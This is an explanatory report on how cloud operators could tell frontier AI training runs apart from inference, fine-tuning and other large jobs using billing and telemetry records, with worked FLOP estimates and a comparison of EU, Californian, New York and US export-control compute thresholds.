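# Large Computing Jobs That Cloud Operators Can Mistake for Frontier AI Training

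## What cloud operators can see, and what a frontier training run looks like

Cloud operators run data centers and rent out the computing capacity. Some of their customers develop AI models and need thousands of accelerators (chips built for massively parallel arithmetic, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs). Under several proposals for governing AI, operators would help with enforcement by noticing when a customer carries out a frontier training run, meaning the training of one of the most compute-intensive models of its time, and checking that the customer has met its legal duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for this and argues that operators could do much of it with records they already keep, without reading a customer's code or data. However, other large computing jobs leave similar records.

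If a tenant rents 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days and keeps nearly all of them busy day and night, the operator knows the size of the order, the dates and the account that paid. It can conclude that the tenant had the means to train a very large model. The operator can't tell from this information whether the tenant did so, because the same chips could have spent the 70 days answering chatbot queries or running dozens of small experiments. The figures are close to those of Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, a frontier model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents that run in unusual detail. Clusters have grown since then. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, refers to single jobs on more than a hundred thousand GPUs.

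### One training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, by repeating one short routine. Llama 3 405B took roughly a million of these repetitions, called steps. Each step starts with a batch of text, about 16 million tokens (word fragments) at full scale. A model with 405 billion parameters does not fit on one chip, so Meta arranged the 16,384 chips in 128 groups of 128. Each group split the model across its chips and processed its own share of the batch.

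In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model to compute its predictions. This is mostly matrix multiplication, and it pushes power draw close to the chips' rated maximum. Memory fills with intermediate results, called activations, which the chips will soon need again. Network traffic flows inside each group because its chips hold different pieces of the same model.

The backward pass runs through the model in reverse and computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Power draw stays high. The chips free the activations as they go, but an operator may see little of this drop in memory use because training software commonly reserves a large block of memory early and manages it internally.

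Each group has now processed a different part of the batch, so the groups have different gradients. An operation called all-reduce sums or averages the gradients across the network until every group has the same values. Traffic between servers surges while the arithmetic units wait, and power can drop close to the idle level. The chips then apply the shared gradients to their parameters. This weight update involves little arithmetic but a good deal of memory traffic. It distinguishes training from inference, which runs a trained model to produce outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Heim and colleagues list the rewriting of weights in memory as a sign that a customer would find hard to disguise, but operators currently have no way to observe it.

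No chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the exchange, so a large run's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Choukse and colleagues put the interval between drops at a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), compute-heavy phases typically take up 55 to 80% of each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) describes large clusters that shed 80 to 95% of their load in fractions of a second.

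The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume after a failure. Each chip in the Llama 3 run wrote between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. If all 16,384 chips had written the full 4 gigabytes, the total would have been about 65 terabytes, which a storage system with a peak speed of 7 terabytes per second could write in about nine seconds. Storage records therefore show short bursts of writing, and power use dips again while the chips wait.

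### What the operator records

Heim and colleagues sort the information about a job into layers, according to how close it comes to the customer's own work. (They treat names, addresses and payment details separately, as a means of checking who the customer is.)

| Layer | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chips ordered, network setup, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
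| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Server | Activity of each chip's cores, memory traffic | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Depends on the method of checking |

The measurements in the cluster and server layers are telemetry, meaning routine hardware readings that do not touch code or data. Server readings are harder to get when the customer rents "bare metal", a machine on which the customer controls all the software. By design, the operator normally sees nothing at the bottom of the table. Checking a training dataset or a model's architecture would require either the customer's cooperation or hardware that can prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest. Such hardware is still largely a research project.

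Cloud operators can use billing records for a first rough sorting, since few customers ever rent enough hardware for a frontier run. Among the jobs that remain, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run of 2024 to combine tens of thousands of accelerators, a fairly constant rate of arithmetic, recognizable patterns of traffic between chips, and little contact with the outside internet. They interviewed six commercial operators and learned that many already gather this kind of data to tune their services. The interviews are evidence that the data exist, but the list of signs is an expectation about what training looks like, and Heim and colleagues warn that the signs will shift as algorithms and hardware change. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists workload classification, which means inferring from telemetry what kind of job is running,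 as an unsolved problem.

Ordinary logs are also too coarse to show the fastest changes in power draw. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe the power records of a Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The power supply in each rack produces a reading every 100 milliseconds, averages the readings over one second, and passes a value to the log every few seconds. A dip that recurs every 20 seconds would still show in the log, but one that recurs every second would mostly disappear.

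The rhythm can also disappear for innocent reasons, so a flat power trace is weak evidence that a job is not training. Synchronized swings of tens of megawatts can damage equipment and disturb the electricity grid, which gives operators and developers good reason to remove them. Meta's engineers wrote a program that fills the gaps with dummy calculations, using up to 800 watts per chip. It slowed applications by less than 3%, a customer could switch it on with a single setting, and it completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale training cluster. Developers also overlap communication with computation to save time, which changes the power trace. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) found power peaks up to 25% higher with overlap than without.

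High, steady power is also poor evidence that a job is training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) replayed a steady stream of user requests to a language model, and the GPU stayed near its power limit throughout. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows that inference power mostly follows the number of requests in progress. A service with constant demand therefore draws constant power.

### Counting the arithmetic

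Power and traffic bear on the kind of job. Its size calls for compute accounting, an estimate of how many FLOP (floating-point operations, single calculations such as a multiplication or an addition) a job or a customer has used. Three formulas do most of the work:

- Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- Inference: FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
- Any job: FLOP ≤ chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip

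The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token in the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, because the chips must compute gradients for both the weights and the activations, so the two passes together take about 6 operations. The word "active" is there because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the training formula needs the same correction for them. Both formulas are rules of thumb that leave out some of the arithmetic, notably part of the computation for long texts.

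Llama 3 provides a check on the training formula. Meta calculated that, with a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it should train a model of 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 402 billion × 16.55 trillion, or about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 5% over the budget. For inference, a finished model of 405 billion parameters, all active, would need 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, to process a trillion tokens. It would have to process nearly 50 trillion tokens to use as much arithmetic as its training did.

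An operator can rarely apply either formula without relying on the customer's word, because parameter and token counts belong to the workload layer. It can calculate the ceiling from only billing records and a data sheet. Llama 3's chips each performed 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, which Meta gives as 38 to 43% of the maximum, so the peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. For the tenant with 16,384 chips and 70 days (about 6 million seconds), the ceiling is 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 400 trillion operations per second per chip that Meta achieved on that many chips, the actual total would be 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

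The gap of two and a half times is ordinary. A monitoring tool may report that the tenant's chips were busy almost 100% of the time, even though they achieved only 41% of their peak arithmetic rate, and both figures can be called "utilization". The peak also depends on the number format. Meta's figures are for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a strict ceiling for this tenant would be nearer 2 × 10²⁶. Published estimates can also be off. Heim and colleagues equate a run of 10²⁶ operations with about 60,000 H100s working for 90 days at 34% utilization, but at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s those figures give about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

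The ceiling is loose but useful, because it holds whatever the customer was doing. If the ceiling for everything a customer rented is below a rule's compute threshold, no single job on that hardware can have crossed the threshold, though the customer may have rented more elsewhere. If the ceiling is above the threshold, it shows only that a frontier run was possible.

The same formula gives the length of a step. A batch of 16 million tokens for a model of 405 billion parameters needs about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 16,384 chips running at 400 trillion operations per second each deliver 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. One step lasts about six seconds, which is uncomfortably close to the few seconds between entries in a log like Meta's.

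How close a job can get to a chip's peak speed depends largely on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. When a model writes one token for one user, the chip fetches each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, an intensity of about 1. In training, thousands of tokens share each fetch, and the intensity runs into the hundreds or thousands. A chip that computes 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second needs around 300 operations per byte to stay fully busy. A job below that level is memory-bound, because the arithmetic units wait for data, and a job above it is compute-bound. A job that waits for the network is communication-bound. Intensity also affects how much a job gains from extra power. On the GB200, Ardestani and colleagues found that 8-bit matrix multiplications with an intensity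 below about 1,500 hardly ran faster when they gave the chip more power. An operator with access to server readings can estimate intensity by comparing arithmetic with memory traffic, and many kinds of non-AI work differ from training on this measure.

### Errors of type and errors of size

An operator that suspects a tenant of frontier training can be wrong in two ways. It makes an error of type if the job is something other than training, such as serving a model to users or simulating the weather. It makes an error of size if the job is training but is too small to count as frontier training under the applicable rule. These thresholds differ between laws.

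Better telemetry helps more with identifying a job's type than its scale, because small training jobs go through the same steps as large ones and produce similar patterns. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) records the power used in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, on a model with 70 billion parameters. The trace shows the familiar alternation between computation and communication. An operator who correctly classified this job as training would still be wrong to report it as a frontier run. The size of the rental doesn't reliably show the size of a job either, since the tenant's 16,384 chips could be running 64 separate training jobs on 256 chips each.

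Measuring such errors requires counting them. The figures below are from an invented example in which an operator reviews 1,000 large jobs and flags some of them as frontier training.

| What the job really is | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Smaller training | 38 | 342 | 380 |
| Not training | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| All jobs | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

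The detection rate is the share of frontier runs that the operator flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. A false positive is a flagged job that is not frontier training under the rule. There are 50 of these, 38 errors of size and 12 of type. The false-positive rate is the share of non-frontier jobs that the operator flags, here 50 of 980, or about 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 68, or 26%. Most flags are therefore wrong, even though the operator flags only about one in twenty non-frontier jobs.

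All of these figures depend on what the operator is trying to identify. If the operator had asked only whether a flagged job was training of any size, the 38 flags that were wrong only about size would have counted as correct, and the precision of the same 68 flags would have been 82%.

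## Legal thresholds and the ordinary work that crosses them

Whether a flagged job is a false positive depends on the rule, and the rules measure different things. Suppose the tenant with 16,384 H100s used all of them for 70 days on a single training run of 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but not California's threshold of 10²⁶. A US export rule of November 2026 doesn't count operations. If the data center is outside the United States and the tenant's parent company is in Beijing, that rule requires a license even if the chips are used only for weather forecasting.

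The table compares seven rules by what they measure: the operations used for one model, the capacity of a cluster or that a customer can access, and the customer's identity. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. Country Group D:5 is the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

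| Rule | What it measures | Who must act | What counts, what is exempt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Operations on one model (10²⁶); capacity of a cluster (10²⁰ per second) | Developers; owners of clusters | No method of counting | Rescinded January 2025 |
| US proposal, January 2024 | Identity of foreign cloud customers; their training of certain large models | US cloud operators | Technical line left for later | Proposal only |
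| US proposal, September 2024 | Operations in a training run (10²⁶); capacity of a cluster (10²⁰ per second) | US developers; owners of clusters | Cluster capacity counts whatever the work | Proposal only |
| EU AI Act | Total operations on one model (10²⁵) | Developers | Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning count | In force; these duties since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Operations on one model (10²⁶) | Developers | Original run and later modifications count | In force since January 2026 |
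| New York RAISE Act | Operations on one model (10²⁶) | Developers | Close to California's law | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US export rule, November 2026 | Capacity provided to companies based in Macau or Group D:5 (12 million aggregate TPP) | Chip exporters; operators abroad | All work counts except commercial recommender systems | In force since November 19, 2026 |

### Counting the operations in a model

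The 10²⁶ threshold entered US policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies developing a model above it had to report to the federal government on the training, their protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not say how to count computation toward these thresholds, so developers had no official answer on whether to include their experiments. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

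In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed turning the order into a regular reporting duty. Sheppard Mullin, in *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), describes quarterly reports on large clusters and on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, including any about work planned for the next six months. Because the 10²⁶ threshold applied to individual training runs, a literal reading would have counted a run that passed it and then failed, but not 2,000 experiments of 10²³ operations each, which together total twice the threshold.

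The EU sets a lower threshold and counts more kinds of computation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can contest the classification. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that courts and officials use to interpret the Act, the count covers all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count synthetic data generation.

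An operator can correctly identify a job as inference, and the job can still legally count as training compute. This happens when a customer has one model write training text for another. If the customer spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on generating the text and 9 × 10²⁴ on training the new model, the total under Recital 111 is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Generating the same amount of text on the same chips for paying readers would add nothing to that total. The operator can't tell these cases apart from telemetry because they differ in what the customer later does with the output.

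The guidelines also accept two ways of estimating the total. A developer can apply the training formula to its model, or multiply the maximum computation its chips could have performed by the share they achieved. For companies that modify someone else's model, the guidelines set a rough threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. A company that uses more than this for its modification takes on a developer's duties for the modified version.

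California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the training text can't be sure whether its model counts as a frontier model. The AI Act is clear about such a case. Under SB 53, frontier developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely resembles SB 53.

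The texts are least clear about failed runs and small experiments. Recital 111 doesn't mention them. If a developer throws away both the weights and the data from an abandoned run, nothing from it enters the finished model, which is a good reason to leave it out of the total. But developers run many experiments to choose better settings for the final run, and one could argue that these are activities meant to improve the model. SB 53 is clearer about failed frontier runs. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the run fails in the first week. A collection of unrelated small runs doesn't make it one, however many operations they total.

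### What operators themselves must do

The EU, Californian and New York thresholds put duties on developers. A company that only rents out chips has no duty under them to report that a customer has crossed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop models, and in that role they have the same duties as other developers. Operators could flag large jobs to help regulators find developers that failed to report, as Heim and colleagues propose, but this would need a further legal duty or a voluntary agreement. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill containing such a duty, SB 1047. It would have required operators of large clusters to assess whether a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left the provision out.

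The federal proposal that came closest to workload classification was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). It would have required US providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, under an executive order of January 2021. Under Executive Order 14110, providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The bureau planned to set the technical criteria for those models later, so operators could not tell from the proposal which jobs to report. Rescinding Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports, but the 2021 order on customer identity remained.

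The cluster thresholds impose a simpler duty, because owners only have to know their own equipment. Under the September 2024 proposal, as Sheppard Mullin describes it, a cluster was reportable if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical peak for AI training exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that peak takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 using 8-bit. Such a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. A laboratory that used it only to simulate fusion reactors would still have been correct to report it, because the duty depended on the cluster's hardware and applied whatever its use.

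### The export rule of November 2026

The newest rule combines capacity with identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means that it binds companies while the bureau is still collecting comments. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), give January 19, 2027 as the closing date for these. (The text has "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.)

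US rules already prohibited unlicensed sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

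A supplier now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will go to such a data center. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

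The duty extends to operators because the bureau treats a change of customer as a new transfer, even if no chip moves. This would happen if a data center in Jakarta bought its chips for Indonesian banks and later rented them to a Chinese company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the duty binds anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and there is no exception for American companies' data centers abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule's text does not cover chips installed in data centers inside the United States, because those chips have never been exported.

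The same article converts the threshold into hardware. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or twice that on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length removes the ambiguity over number formats that affects ceilings in FLOP. Crossing the threshold of 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of the GB200 system with 72 chips each.

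These 758 chips cross the threshold whether they train a language model, answer queries, render a film or sit idle. They are far too few for a quick frontier run. At 40% of their combined 16-bit peak of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced, allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP per year without a license, more than twice the total for these chips.

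A weather forecaster in Beijing needs a license for 800 H100s because of the rental and the address, so the case is not a false positive under this rule. The objection that the rule catches harmless work is a criticism of the scope the bureau chose, and better telemetry would not answer it. The bureau's stated concern is computing power at a level that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, so inference falls within the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

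An operator can still make mistakes, mostly in identifying ownership and adding up totals. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the rule extends to a customer's customers. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owners comes under it if it rents chips to train models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or merely provides models to a Chinese company. The operator can see that its tenant is Singaporean and its cluster is busy, but whether the output goes to a Chinese company depends on the tenant's contracts, which power traces don't reveal.

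Adding up capacity is difficult for two reasons. First, capacity counts across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads through physical or digital connections. A customer with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta may therefore be over the threshold even though neither site is. Second, it is unclear whether separate customers count together. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each have 6.3 million TPP individually and 12.7 million combined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track capacity for each customer group, which would leave both companies below the threshold. WilmerHale describes the count as the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data center, which fits a combined total better. Given this uncertainty,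 a cautious operator would add the two companies' capacity together.

Staying below 12 million TPP isn't always enough. The bureau now interprets a 2023 control as applying when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data center, meaning it has more than 50% of the computing power. A Chinese customer with 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small facility has only 9.5 million TPP but is the main user. The National Law Review article criticizes the bureau for presenting this as what the 2023 rule had always meant. Lawyers had good grounds for thinking otherwise, since the bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule, since Congress has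 not passed the bill that would have explicitly granted power over remote access.

Operators that already have restricted customers must hold a license within 90 days, a deadline that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates as February 17, 2027. A pending application is not enough. If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

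Under part of the rule, shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, regardless of who rents the chips or how they are used. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are excluded. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a separate exception for certain preapproved companies.

### Recommender systems, the one exempt kind of work

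The rule has one exemption based on the type of job. According to its official summary, the license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The bureau reasoned that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

WilmerHale quote a narrow definition that covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) says companies use these systems "primarily" for such purposes, but an operator should go by the definition. A cluster that trains a shop's recommender during the day and a chatbot at night does not meet it. The supplier must also report the arrangement to the bureau, with details that Katten say include the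 customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made.

Systems that generate new text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify for the exemption. The boundary is less clear for a recommender that uses a language model internally, for example to summarize product descriptions before ranking them. WilmerHale describes the exclusion as covering systems designed or used to generate new content, so one could argue that this recommender still qualifies because it only ranks. Under the stricter version in Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), any system that incorporates a generative model loses the exemption.

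According to Katten, one passage of the preamble is hard to reconcile with an exemption, because it says that operators that serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten therefore recommends that companies confirm the exemption before relying on it.

Telemetry is of limited help in identifying exempt jobs because developers train large recommenders in the same steps as other neural networks. Even after a classifier correctly labels a job "training", the operator would need to know what the model produces and whether the customer uses the chips for anything else to tell if the job is exempt. Both facts belong to the workload layer, which operators normally can't see.

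The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule), among the rules that the November 2026 rule replaced, introduced a control on the weights of advanced models. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Under conditions that CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, still showed in August 2026, approved foreign data centers could fine-tune such a model with up to 25% of the operations of its original training and could rent out capacity for inference. An operator under those conditions would have needed to distinguish fine-tuning from inference and measure the operations used for fine-tuning. Holland & Knight report that the new rule removes both the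 control on weights and the program for approved data centers.

### A month on 10,000 H100s

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At a peak of 990 trillion operations per second per chip, they could perform at most 10,000 × 2.59 million seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of peak, they would perform about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 3% above the EU threshold.

Meta's chips achieved between 38 and 43% of their peak in the Llama 3 run, and over this range the month's total goes from 0.97 to 1.10 × 10²⁵ operations. Even an operator with perfect billing records who knew that the job was a single training run couldn't tell whether the customer had crossed 10²⁵. The rental can't cross the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ unless the customer does more of the training elsewhere or in another month, because even the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic is about 5.1 × 10²⁵. The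 rental's TPP is 158 million, 13 times the limit in the export rule, regardless of how long the rental lasts.

The next table applies three of the rules to different uses of the same chips. The last column assumes that the data center is in Malaysia and the customer's parent company is in China.

| Use of the 10,000 chips | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
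| One training run at 40% of peak | Just over 10²⁵ | Below 10²⁶ | License |
| Generating training data for a new model | Adds to the new model's total | Not mentioned in the definition | License |
| 100 unrelated experiments of 10²³ FLOP each | Each far below 10²⁵ | Each far below 10²⁶ | License |
| Answering users' queries | Not training | Not training | License |
| Weather simulation without AI | No model | No model | License |
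| Training a shop's recommender | Normally not a general-purpose model | Below 10²⁶ | Exempt if the use is exclusive and the supplier reports it |

If the same chips were in Virginia, the license requirements in the last column would not apply, because the rule does not cover data centers in the United States. The January 2024 proposal would have required the operator there to verify the foreign customer's identity, but it is not in force.

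## Inference fleets and synthetic data generation

Running a chatbot and using a model to write training text for its developer are both inference. Size alone is a poor guide to whether a job is inference or frontier training, because serving a popular model can use as many chips as a training run, occupy them for longer and perform more operations.

### How a fleet serves a large model

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least three. A company would more likely give it a full server of eight, because users' conversations take up memory too. A replica is a group of chips that holds one complete copy of the model. A fleet has many replicas, and software called a load balancer passes each request to a replica with room for it.

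The replica first processes the user's prompt, a phase called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can run hundreds or thousands of its tokens through the model at once. They keep some of each token's intermediate results in an in-memory store called the key-value cache to avoid computing them again.

In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chips must run the whole model again for every token, reading the weights and the cache each time. To produce more tokens per pass, a replica usually decodes for many users at once.

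Prefill closely resembles the forward pass of training because the chips multiply the same kinds of matrices on similarly large blocks of text. The chips in a replica also exchange partial results at every layer, often with the same all-reduce operation that combines gradients in training. An operator looking at a single server could therefore see busy chips, nearly full memory and constant internal traffic during either inference or training.

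The difference is clearer in the traffic between replicas. In the Llama 3 run, each of the 128 groups had to combine about 810 gigabytes of gradients (at two bytes each) with the other groups' gradients in every step, and a step took about six seconds. If 128 replicas served the same model to users, they would have no gradients to exchange. A replica that writes 10,000 tokens per second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text per second.

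Replicas also don't wait for each other, so their power dips come at different times and largely cancel out across the fleet. In a synchronized training run, power dips on all the chips together. When a replica crashes, the load balancer can send its requests to other replicas, but a crash in one group of chips normally interrupts the whole training job until the developer restarts it from a checkpoint.

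Inference can also produce heavy traffic between servers. Some companies run prefill and decode on separate chips because the two phases have different hardware requirements, and they then have to move the key-value cache between the chips. For Llama 3 405B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so a 10,000-token prompt requires a transfer of about 5 gigabytes. Large mixture-of-experts models can also span several servers that exchange data at every layer. To distinguish inference from training, an operator would need to know which servers exchange data and when, because the total volume could be high in either case.

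Some experimental evidence supports using traffic as a sign of training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings from Nvidia chips. They report that it learned to recognize the communication between chips during distributed training of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the experiment covered traffic within a server but not across a cluster. They also say they did not test serving many users at once, which is what an inference fleet ordinarily does.

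### Signs that come from having users

A service whose users are mostly in one region should get fewer requests at night. Its power use should fall too, since inference power rises and falls with the number of requests in progress, and this hours-long swing would be visible even in a coarse power log. Constant small exchanges with the outside internet are another sign of users, since Heim and colleagues expect a training run to have little outside contact.

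A daily cycle in load is good evidence that a cluster is serving people, but many fleets may not have one. A company with users on every continent has a flatter load, and it can fill quiet hours with work that nobody is waiting for. Software agents also keep working while their users sleep. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced search agents that gather information in the background day and night, and a personal agent that runs around the clock on Google's servers (*I/O 2026*, 2026). The more of a fleet's requests come from such agents, the less its load will depend on when people are awake.

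The choice of hardware may become more useful in future for telling inference from training. Pichai also described Google's first generation of TPUs with separate designs for training and inference, called 8t and 8i. A customer that orders thousands of 8i chips is probably planning to serve a model, and the operator can infer this from the order alone. However, the inference label doesn't prevent the customer from using the chips for other work.

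The spread of a job across data centers is a less reliable sign of inference. Inference replicas can run at different sites because they exchange little data, but Google can now also distribute one training run over several sites and more than a million TPUs, according to Pichai. An operator could therefore mistake a widely spread training run for inference.

### A month of inference in FLOP

Large inference fleets easily pass the legal thresholds for training compute. By the inference formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 10¹⁵ tokens in a month uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the compute budget of Llama 3 405B. The fleet would reach the EU threshold for one model, 10²⁵ operations, every day and a half, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ every 15 days. None of this compute is training, so an operator that reported the fleet because of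 its total would be mistaking inference for training.

The example is close to real volumes. Google said in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that its model APIs, which outside developers use, were processing about 22 billion tokens per minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. That rate comes to 9.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens over 30 days. Pichai's total for all of Google's products in May was more than 3.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens per month, about seven times the figure a year earlier.

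Google does not publish the number of active parameters in its Gemini models, so the table gives results for two assumed sizes. The last column shows how many H100s the larger size would need if they ran at 20% of their 16-bit peak. The 20% is also an assumption, set low because decode makes poor use of the arithmetic units.

| Source of the tokens | Tokens per month | FLOP at 10 billion active parameters | FLOP at 100 billion | H100s for the larger model |
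|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 390,000 |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 million |
| Google's model APIs, mid-2026 | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 370,000 |
| Google's own developer tools, May 2026 | 9 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 35,000 |
| A company using a trillion tokens per day | 3 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 12,000 |

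Pichai said that top companies process about a trillion tokens per day, so the last row is not an extreme case. At that rate, a company running a model with 100 billion active parameters would perform 10²⁵ operations in 50 days. It would use 12,000 chips, which is fewer than Meta used for Llama 3 but enough to appear in any review of large rentals.

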